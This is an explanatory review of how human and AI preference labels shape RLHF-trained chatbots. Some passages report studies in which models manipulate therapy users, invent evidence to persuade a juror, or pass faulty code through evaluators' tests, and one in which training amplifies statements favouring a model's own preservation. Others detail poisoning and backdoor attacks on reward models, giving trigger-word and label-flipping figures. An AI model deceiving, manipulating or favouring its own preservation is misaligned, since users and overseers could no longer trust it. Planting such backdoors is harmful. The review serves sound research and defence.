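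In one demonstration, researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but repeatedly used the word "AI". The other didn't use the word but was unhelpful and told the user to do harmful things. The researchers then put the model through RLHF, with GPT-4.1 ranking the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to almost 100%, both with reinforcement learning against a reward model and with DPO.

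Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned the word "AI". GPT-4.1 chose the answer without the word 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

To see whether people would produce the same kind of labels, the researchers gave 20 people 50 prompts each and asked them to pick the best and worst of four answers to each prompt. The answer picked as best contained "AI" and the one picked as worst did not 36.05% of the time, while the reverse happened 1.31% of the time. The raters were doing their job properly, since the answers they rejected were worse.

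The slant spread only when it was correlated with quality. Hahm and colleagues trained a control model whose answers were about equally good with and without the word, and best-of-N sampling did not increase the slant. When the slanted answers were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% at N = 16. The slant also spread without the special phrase. In a model that mixed the two kinds of answer on all prompts, the share of slanted answers rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.

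A neutral reward model does not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that scored answers higher without the word, and best-of-N sampling still made the word more common. The formula for how training changes the odds of a trait shows why. Suppose 20% of answers are slanted, and a reward model that gives the slant no weight scores them one point higher than the rest because they are more helpful. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of a slanted answer by exp(5), or 148, and the slanted share rises to 97%. This happens even though the reward model scores quality correctly, because the policy produces no equally good answers without the slant.

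The method worked for all nine other slants tested with best-of-N, including promotion of Coca-Cola, claims that one gender is superior, and statements in favour of the model's own preservation. Defences mostly made answers more neutral but worse. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of answers with the word to 59% and 67%, but their policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. The policy from a third reward model, which let the word spread to every answer, won over 90% of the time. Collecting new preference data and retraining over five rounds also suppressed the slant, but again lowered quality somewhat.

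The main caveat is that Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained an extreme link between slant and quality into the model. They say it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. The effect was much smaller when they used the slanted preference data to train two other models without the link. The share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. But even when only 5% of the pairs favoured a slanted answer over a plain one and the rest came from an ordinary dataset, best-of-N amplified the word about as much as with the original data.

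### Does the model intend it?

Alignment tampering requires no intention, since the model does not have to represent the raters or know that it is in training. Wen and colleagues call the effect they found "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. Their results do not show what the model was aiming at. Training had rewarded programs for passing similar easy tests, which could explain why faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests, whether or not the model represented what a person would check.

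They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the RLHF model's programs it did little better than guessing. This could mean that the RLHF model had no internal sign of deception, or that it had one the detector wasn't built to pick up.

Williams and colleagues looked for intent in the reasoning that their therapy model wrote before replying. The reasoning often described manipulating or deceiving users, almost always for their supposed benefit, and rarely included explicitly harmful motives. This would be evidence of intent if the written reasoning reflected how the model arrived at its responses, but it may not. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, and they suspect that it had absorbed the justifications it gave to users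 and repeated them in its reasoning.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The models had a fixed list of evidence and were rewarded for how far they moved an AI juror towards a conviction. When the juror started out doubtful, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against a doubtful juror invented evidence in nearly all cases, compared with 73% for those trained against a neutral one, so making the juror more sceptical did not protect it.

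Wei and colleagues then showed the models their invented claims and asked whether each was true, given the evidence. They classed a claim as deception if the model recognised it as unsupported but made it anyway, and as hallucination if the model accepted it as true. They found both. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their inventions, even though these became easier to spot.

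Models also accepted more of their own fabricated claims when asked about them during the trial than when asked separately. Wei and colleagues interpret this as hallucination under pressure, but a model still playing the prosecutor might also defend a claim that it could otherwise recognise as false. The experiment also gave the models an explicit goal of persuading someone, which an ordinary chatbot does not have.

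Wei and colleagues found that teaching the models to recognise inventions did not, on its own, reliably make them more honest, which suggests that not all the inventions were honest mistakes. Combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few clean examples, and a penalty for misleading ones gave the best balance between honesty and persuasiveness.

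## How much damage can careless or hostile raters do?

Some raters don't try to judge well. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 article in 404 Media, reports that firms supplying raters to OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. One contractor told the reporter that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another shared an apparent termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, one of the suppliers, says its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they don't show how common the practice is.

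Another contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, described sabotaging the ratings by either clicking at random or choosing the worst response. The contractor doubted that this mattered much because hundreds of other people were rating too.

If a rater asks a chatbot for the answer, the developer gets an AI's label but believes it came from a person. That label may be better than a tired person's guess. But if three raters ask the same chatbot, the developer gets something close to one opinion, and their agreement makes the label look more reliable than it is.

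The best-known estimate of AI use by crowdworkers is old and concerns writing summaries rather than comparing responses. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used keystroke records and a detector of machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of workers used a language model to summarise abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved this. Raters have less to gain from a chatbot than writers do, because choosing between two responses takes only a click, but they also leave no text to check for AI use.

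Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine into written work that Scale AI, a large supplier, managed for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of these contributors still got paid, and that some got around bans by disguising their location. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before delivering work to customers.

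### Errors that come from the job

Some raters who look careless are doing what the job rewards. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training, and the report also lists unclear evaluation criteria as a problem. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and not all respondents rated chatbots.

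Raters for Google's Bard chatbot had described similar pressure in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), one said an automated system flagged people for taking too long, a claim Google disputed. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes instructions to raters: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example involved assessing Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug.

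Raters who follow such instructions will all judge a medical answer largely by how it reads, so time pressure can produce shared errors as well as random ones. Dismissing the fastest workers would not fix this if the target time is too short for anyone to check a dose.

### Sabotage without a target

The saboteur was probably right to doubt having much effect. Scattered reversals act like random label noise, which shrinks the reward gaps between responses but keeps the responses in the right order. If honest raters choose the better response 80% of the time and saboteurs always reverse the choice they would honestly make, the better response still gets 79.4% of the labels when saboteurs supply 1% of them, and 74% when they supply 10%.

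This reassurance applies only when the bad labels are spread across the whole dataset. An attacker who wants one particular change can concentrate them.

### A secret trigger word

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious rater who both writes prompts and labels the responses. The rater wants a backdoor, meaning that the finished model behaves safely until someone includes a secret word in a prompt. The researchers simulated this by altering part of Anthropic's 2022 preference data. They then measured how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless response above the harmful one, and whether the backdoor survived in the trained policy:

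| Labels the attacker controls | Reward model accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with the secret word | Backdoor in the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only for one topic or with longer training |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |

The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the policy. Corrupting 0.5% of the labels, or 212, cut its accuracy with the secret word to 42.5%. Corrupting the policy took about 5%, or some 2,100 labels. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week could produce 212 labels in about a day and 2,100 in about two weeks. Policies with 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same share of corrupted labels as those with 7 billion.

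One reason for the difference is that the attacker can label the reward model's training data but cannot control the responses the policy produces during reinforcement learning. The policy has to produce a harmful response before the corrupted reward can reinforce it. The secret word appears only in the attacker's prompts, so the policy has fewer chances to learn the behaviour when there are fewer of those prompts.

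Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training.

### Making a model wordier

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who could only reverse existing labels, not write prompts. The attacker wanted to make the model's answers longer, which would raise the bill for customers who pay by the token. The attacker could see the whole dataset and choose which 5% of the labels to reverse.

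The reward model changed modestly. It scored the longer of two responses higher in 50.2% of pairs, up from 41.5%, and its accuracy at recognising the safer response fell by one point. The policy changed more visibly. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73.1% of its answers were longer than those of a model trained on clean labels.

When the researchers picked the 5% at random from pairs where raters had rejected the longer response, 57.1% of answers were longer. Those reversals all favoured length too, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing carefully among labels that would all help the attack. Reversing labels at random across the whole dataset would presumably have had an even weaker effect. Careful selection also hid the attack better, because 9.9% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 13.7% after random selection and 7.4% with clean labels.

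Few raters could carry out this attack, because it requires access to everyone's labels. An insider at a data supplier would be a more plausible attacker.

### Attacks through ordinary votes

An attacker may be able to corrupt training as an ordinary chatbot user, without being hired as a rater. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who can only write prompts and vote responses up or down. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on 2,000 votes, 200 of them malicious, without a separate reward model.

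On multiple-choice questions, the model chose false claims about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag", as much as 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The results were different for open-ended questions. The model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers, but it mostly went back to its original knowledge when asked about the false claims. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were malicious, it repeated a false claim in only 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. They also tried DPO and describe the effect as comparable,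 but the effect on multiple-choice questions was only about 11%.

Other work with DPO shows a similar difference between what a model prefers and what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker controlled 10% of the preference pairs and wanted the model to criticise AI in response to certain prompts. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one and 7% with the other. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO. The share an attacker needs evidently depends on the model and the goal, so no single percentage is a safe limit.

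### Why a few aimed labels can matter

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 labels and one hostile rater supplies another 200, or 0.5% of the total. Only 100 of the honest labels concern a certain drug, and 80 of them favour the correct advice. If the rater spreads 200 reversed labels over all subjects, support for the correct advice drops from 80% to about 79.7%. If all 200 concern the drug, it drops to

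80 / (100 + 200) = 27%

and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong advice. Average accuracy barely changes, because the drug makes up such a small part of the data. A secret word is the extreme case, since no honest rater uses it and the attacker supplies all the evidence about it.

Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why extra honest votes did so little. The malicious votes all pushed the model in one direction, while the honest votes came from a general-purpose dataset and mostly concerned other subjects, so they did not counteract the malicious ones. On a real service, other users would also ask about the stock market, and their votes could counteract the false news. Popular subjects should therefore be harder to attack than obscure ones.

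The damage also depends on whether the attacker reverses honest labels or adds new ones. To overturn an 80–20 majority among 100 labels, an attacker must reverse 31, which leaves 49 against 51, or add 61. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the fewest reversals needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many.

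### What each check catches

Developers and their suppliers use several kinds of quality control, which catch different failures:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items with known answers | Random clicking, and sabotage of every item | Sabotage of one subject, and raters who use a competent chatbot |
| Repeated items | Random clicking | Consistent sabotage, and habits such as always choosing the longer answer |
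| Several raters per item | One careless or hostile person | Coordinated accounts, and raters who use the same chatbot |
| Outlier checks | Labels that clash with the rest of the data | Bad labels that support each other |
| Human reviewers | Gibberish, implausibly fast work and AI-written comments | A plausible click with no explanation |

Hidden test items work best when they look like the rest of the job. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 90 raters with ordinary comparisons that had a clear answer and with items that contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary comparisons better separated raters who did well on the rest of the task from those who did badly. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred test items, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

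Tests also change how people work. If raters get a bonus for passing, those who are sure to pass can make less effort until they are close to the threshold, where some results depend on luck. In the researchers' model, increasing the test from 100 to 400 items therefore reduces the variance of the pass-or-fail result by a factor of only about 2.3. A related paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), finds that, given enough test items, pay proportional to the test score brings the developer closer to the ideal outcome than a single bonus does.

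That paper also compares reviewers with repeated items. Let η be the share of items that a rater judges carefully, with random clicks on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert reviewer is

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c is high when both people have clear preferences that point the same way. Suppose that a careful rater and the expert would each choose response A 70% of the time. Then c is 0.16, so a fully careful rater agrees with the expert on 58% of such pairs and a half-careful one on 54%. Telling them apart takes many checks. On three of four real datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that a reviewer would need to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater. A developer with enough experts for that could have them do the labelling.

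For repeated items, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is

(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

where δ is the share of carefully judged items on which the second answer is no better than a coin toss. If δ is 0.10, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of answers and a half-careful one 72.5%, which is much easier to detect. But the three-day repeat test described earlier found a rate of only 68%. If those raters were all careful, δ was 0.64, and a half-careful rater would repeat 59%. The test still helps, but it needs more items. It also treats bad raters as careless rather than hostile, and a saboteur who always picks the worse response would pass.

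Having several raters label each pair makes isolated sabotage much harder. If 5% of raters are hostile and the developer assigns three people to each pair at random, hostile raters hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. A single hostile rater can still decide the result when the two honest raters disagree. Random assignment would also obstruct the backdoor attack, which relies on the same person writing a prompt and labelling the responses. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving those jobs to different people. The protection weakens if one person controls several accounts, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work.

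Outlier checks have a mixed record against deliberate attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the 5% of labels that fitted their reward model worst. This reduced the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3%, leaving most of the attack in place, and made the model less safe, with harmful answers rising from 9.9% to 12.0%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes a lack of research on defending fixed datasets against attackers with a specific target.

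Reviewers are the main defence against AI use. Under internal rules that Cox obtained, they should look for an overall pattern, avoid AI detectors, which the rules describe as unreliable, and not reveal what made them suspicious. This can lead to false accusations. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes exposed spreadsheets that labelled some workers as "cheating" and named others whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Spammers can also overwhelm reviewers. A former manager told Inc. that Scale AI had once sent 800 spammers to a single team on the Google project.

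Most of these checks are hard to apply to ordinary users, who have not agreed to take tests or rate the same response twice. A developer can limit how much any one account influences training, but an attacker may open more accounts.

### Known cases

There is no publicly documented case of hostile raters or voters altering a released model. The GPT-4o update that went wrong used ordinary users' ratings, and OpenAI did not blame an attack. There is also no public evidence that the spam in Scale AI's project changed Google's models. The poisoning experiments used small open models, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

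A successful attack might also go unnoticed. Rando and Tramèr's corrupted reward models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary test data, and their policies stayed safe on prompts without the secret word.

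## Do experts give a better training signal than crowdworkers?

A fair comparison needs experts and crowdworkers to judge the same responses, as they did in MultiPref, the dataset of responses from six models that Jha analysed. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

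The 9.2% does not show on its own that expertise made a difference. If all four raters came from the same pool and each independently picked the better response 82% of the time, two unanimous pairs would still contradict each other about 9% of the time, ignoring ties. Jha does not report how often two groups of crowdworkers would contradict each other. But in MT-Bench, a second dataset, two groups that were not ordinary crowdworkers, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

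The two experts disagreed on half of all MultiPref pairs, so if a developer had hired only one expert per pair, the label would often have depended on which expert they hired.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

The experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. A model's rank depends on its win rate, which is an average over all its comparisons, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. If the two groups pick opposite winners in 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons, and switching from crowdworkers to experts turns 50 wins into losses and 42 losses into wins, the model's win rate falls by only 0.8 points. If all 92 changes were from wins to losses, it would fall by 9.2 points.

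In MultiPref, switching between expert and crowdworker raters changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Most models next to each other in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart, but one pair was 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that those two would swap places. By the same method, a change of raters would reorder a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time and a twenty-model one almost always.

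Those last two figures are less certain than they look. Jha checked the method by resampling the MultiPref pairs, which changed the models' order 28% of the time, matching the formula's prediction for six models. But the formula assumes evenly spaced models. With the actual gaps, it gives about 61%, so the match seems to be a coincidence. The general point still holds, because a small change in win rates is more likely to reorder models that are close together.

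A reward model is trained on individual pairs rather than win rates. Jha conjectures that this makes it more sensitive to the choice of raters, but did not test it. If experts and crowdworkers disagree at random, labels on many similar pairs can still outweigh the unusual ones, as those who treat disagreement as noise argue. The risk is that they disagree systematically, depending on some feature of the responses.

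Suppose crowdworkers like invented citations, experts reject them, and all six models invent them equally often. Each model then gains about as many wins from the crowdworkers' mistake as it loses, so the ranking does not reveal the mistake. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would still learn to reward invented citations.

### Three psychiatrists

Experts can disagree even when a mistake could be fatal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

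The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was being rated. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits, and highest on active listening.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although they disagreed slightly more about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Scores for those responses were on average 0.602 points from the three-person mean, compared with 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD.

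In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different approaches:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that did no active harm.
- Psychiatrist B asked whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe but cold answer could fail if it made the person close the chat.
- Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot said that it was an AI and not a professional.

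Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a 4. A thought it was enough for a chatbot to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

This is a real dispute about how a chatbot should behave, but it might harm preference labels less than the low correlations suggest. The version of the statistic that Jafari and colleagues used counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, yet two raters whose scores always differ by two points still prefer the same responses. C would have scored both responses the same on boundaries in at least 85% of randomly chosen pairs, so C's labels for that quality would mostly have been ties, which add little information but do not contradict A's.

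The claim that C was consistently strict is also questionable. C's scores for the severity and likelihood of harm averaged more than 4.7, the highest of the three. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most harm, but they also say that 5 was the best score on every quality, which would mean that C saw the least.

The three raters show that qualified people can disagree this much after practising together, but three is too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists. Only one rater took each approach, so its effects can't be separated from that rater's habits. No rater scored the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters scoring inconsistently. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat it.

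### When clinicians do agree

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement on a very similar subject. The study used 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a group of six judged each conversation, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same safety test, credits narrower questions and a set order for helping AI judges agree with clinicians.

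Two other features probably helped the clinicians agree. The conversations varied widely in quality, with 31% of ratings at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm", so there were clear differences to agree on. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and may have shared its habits.

More importantly, the form had already settled the question that divided psychiatrists A and C. Chatbots are rated lower on it if they fail to remind users that they are AI, so the clinicians only had to agree on whether the chatbot followed this rule, not whether the rule was right. They still disagreed about a quarter of the time. The most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

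Physicians also had mixed agreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. 186 physicians judged whether responses met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case. They agreed on 77.5% of about 29,500 cases, but chance alone would produce agreement on 65%, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of physician disagreement in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians can agree that a good response should admit medical uncertainty.

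Few of the physicians were unusually strict or lenient, and consistent differences between individuals explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may be random, but how much can't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

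Missing information may also explain part of the psychiatrists' dispute. Psychiatrist B said that rating a response meant imagining who would receive it, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. More detail about the user could reduce that kind of disagreement, but it would not settle whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI.

### Agreement and accuracy in other fields

Expert agreement varies widely between fields, although the figures use different statistics and are not strictly comparable:

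| Task | Agreement among experts | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers about code | Weighted kappa of about 0.90 | Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgments first |
| Comparing answers about science | Weighted kappa of about 0.89 | Same filter |
| Judging a chatbot's response to suicide risk | Alpha of 0.77 | A detailed form fixed the standards |
| Checking legal and financial criteria (PRBench) | Kappa of 0.59 | Other experts had already written the criteria |
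| Checking medical criteria (HealthBench) | Kappa of about 0.36 | Estimated from published rates |
| Scoring mental health responses | ICC of 0.09–0.30 | Only three raters |

Experts' high agreement does not prove that they are more accurate, since Wang and colleagues' general pool of raters agreed just as well. Better evidence would be experts finding errors that other raters miss.

Some similar evidence comes from mathematics, where experts working for Yasunaga and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind correct final answers about as often as they did in college exam questions. The study had no crowdworkers, however, so it is unclear how many of the flaws a careful layperson would have found.

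The project also shows that experts need good instructions. In early trials, all three experts agreed on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time. Some had objected to doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues then told them to focus on major errors and omissions, and unanimous agreement rose to 75%.

The clearest direct comparison comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers and professional translators scored ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, two by human translators and eight by machines, on the same scale from 0 to 6.

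The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh. Their average scores for the ten sets of translations all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so they barely distinguished between the sets. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second, at 4.34 and 4.29, and gave the best machine translation 4.03.

A separate group of professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving an overall score, produced the same ranking except for one tie. This makes it unlikely that the first group's ranking was a matter of personal taste. The comparison with crowdworkers is imperfect because each sentence or short passage received three professional ratings but only one crowdworker rating.

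Here, unlike in MultiPref, changing the raters changed the ranking. The machine translation systems were close in quality, and the crowdworkers' errors tended to favour machine translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison across 11 languages in which crowdworkers also accepted machine translations more readily than professionals did. The researchers who ran that comparison suggested that people without translation training miss subtle differences.

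### What happens when a model trains on the labels

No published study appears to have compared a chatbot reward model trained on expert labels with one trained on crowd labels for the same responses. The closest evidence again comes from translation. Google's MetricX predicts how people would score a translation, much as a reward model predicts how they would judge a response. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) describe training it on scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts, and on error markings by professionals.

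For Chinese-to-English translation, whether professionals or non-experts gave better ratings for training depended on who had rated the test data. A model trained on professional ratings did worse than one trained on non-expert ratings when tested against non-experts' ratings, but not when tested against professionals' ratings. The two groups had used different rating methods, so the difference may not come from expertise alone.

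Juraska and colleagues used both professional and non-expert ratings. The professional ratings covered only four language pairs, while the non-expert ratings covered nearly 50. Training on professional ratings alone in the final stage made the model worse at predicting ratings for other languages. Adding one non-expert rating for every four professional ones fixed this without a significant loss on the professional test. More crowd data did not always help, though, and the team left out some batches for poor quality.

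Research on an older task, labelling names in text, suggests that the value of crowd labels depends on how many expert labels are available. According to *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (2021), adding crowd labels helped when experts had labelled 1% or 5% of the sentences. At 25%, simply pooling the two kinds of label gave worse results than using the expert labels alone, but a method designed to account for differences between annotators still benefited from the crowd labels.

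Correct labels clearly matter when a question has a definite answer. MedCalc-Bench tests models on calculating medical risk scores from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues estimated that at least 27% of its test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model on the original answers and, separately, on answers that AI agents had recalculated with search and code tools. On cases that physicians had labelled, the model trained on the recalculated answers was 13.5 percentage points more accurate.

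That experiment shows the value of accurate labels, not of expert labels. GPT-4 helped produce the original answers, so neither version came from crowdworkers. Physicians checked a sample of the new test answers but did not label the training data.

MultiPref already contains the labels needed to test directly whether experts give a better training signal. A researcher could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs, then train a policy against each. The researcher should compare the policies on problems with known answers, or measure whether their advice later worked. If either group graded the results, the policy trained on that group's labels would have an advantage.

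### Questions of fact and questions of professional judgment

The case for experts is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a citation supports a claim or whether a translation leaves out a sentence, because the answer doesn't depend on the raters' values and a trained person may notice an error that others miss. Better instructions or more information can often reduce disagreement on these questions.

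Even factual questions do not always require an expert. If crowdworkers are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of 17 of them is about as accurate as one expert who is right 80% of the time. Majority voting is less accurate than a single crowdworker only on questions that most crowdworkers get wrong.

Questions of professional judgment are about what someone should do once the facts are known, such as how firmly a chatbot should urge a distressed person to call a crisis line. Psychiatrists know more than laypeople about the likely effects, but they may weigh the risks differently from one another. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither of them would defend. Hiring another hundred psychiatrists would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't settle which standard the chatbot should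 follow.

A single response can raise both kinds of question. A reply to someone with suicidal thoughts might give a crisis number that does not work, which is a factual error, and also use a tone that some clinicians find too forceful. A single preference label combines the two. Asking raters about accuracy and tone separately would let the developer rely on experts for accuracy and make an explicit choice about tone.

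Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and keeping their ratings separate instead of averaging them. The developer of a crisis service could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its users. This is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who may not know whether the next user is idly curious or in immediate danger.

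## Do AI judges avoid the faults of human raters?

A common answer is that human and AI labels fail in different ways. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, but he gives no measurements for either claim. Xia and colleagues start from a similar assumption when they describe AI labels as abundant but possibly biased and human labels as limited but accurate. They define bias as a departure from what people prefer, so human labels are unbiased by definition. That definition makes sense if the aim is to match people's choices, but less sense if the aim is true answers, since people sometimes reward errors.

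A developer can use the rule to decide which labels to buy. Suppose people with perfect judgment would split evenly between two kinds of response, and an AI judge picks the first kind 55% of the time. Collecting more AI labels won't reduce that 5-point error. Unbiased human labels have a standard error of 50/√n points, where n is the number of labels, or 5 points for 100 labels and 0.5 for 10,000. Enough human labels would therefore give a more accurate estimate than any number of AI labels. But if human raters also pick the first kind 55% of the time, the developer gains nothing by paying for their labels.

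### Repeating a question and swapping the answers

The best support for the "low noise" half comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). The researchers sent the same comparisons twice to five language models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a varied set of user questions, the models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. People repeated 68% of theirs in the three-day test described earlier, though the conditions differed.

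Small changes to the question can undo this consistency. When Jha showed three open models the MultiPref pairs in both orders, their verdicts reversed on 24% to 45% of pairs. Changing only the output format also had a large effect. One judge rated 500 pairs twice on a five-point scale, giving its rating once inside a short block of structured data and once as a bare digit, and the two ratings matched on only 47.2% of pairs. The format change moved 146 verdicts from response A to response B and only three the other way. Jha traced the shift to the symbols around the digit.

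Random inconsistency cannot explain why some AI judges reverse their verdicts more than 50% of the time when the same two responses are shown in the opposite order. If a judge ignores order and picks a given response with probability p each time, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.50. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a reversal rate of 55.4% across four older families of open models, and 78.8% for Gemma 2, so order must have influenced those judges' verdicts.

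A developer can turn this bias into noise by shuffling the order of the responses. If a verdict depends only on position, shuffling makes the label random, so it is wrong about half the time. A reversal rate of 24% then does about as much harm as flipping 12% of the labels at random, and a rate of 45% about as much as flipping 22%. Shuffling should also help with the format effect, because that effect favoured a position rather than a type of response.

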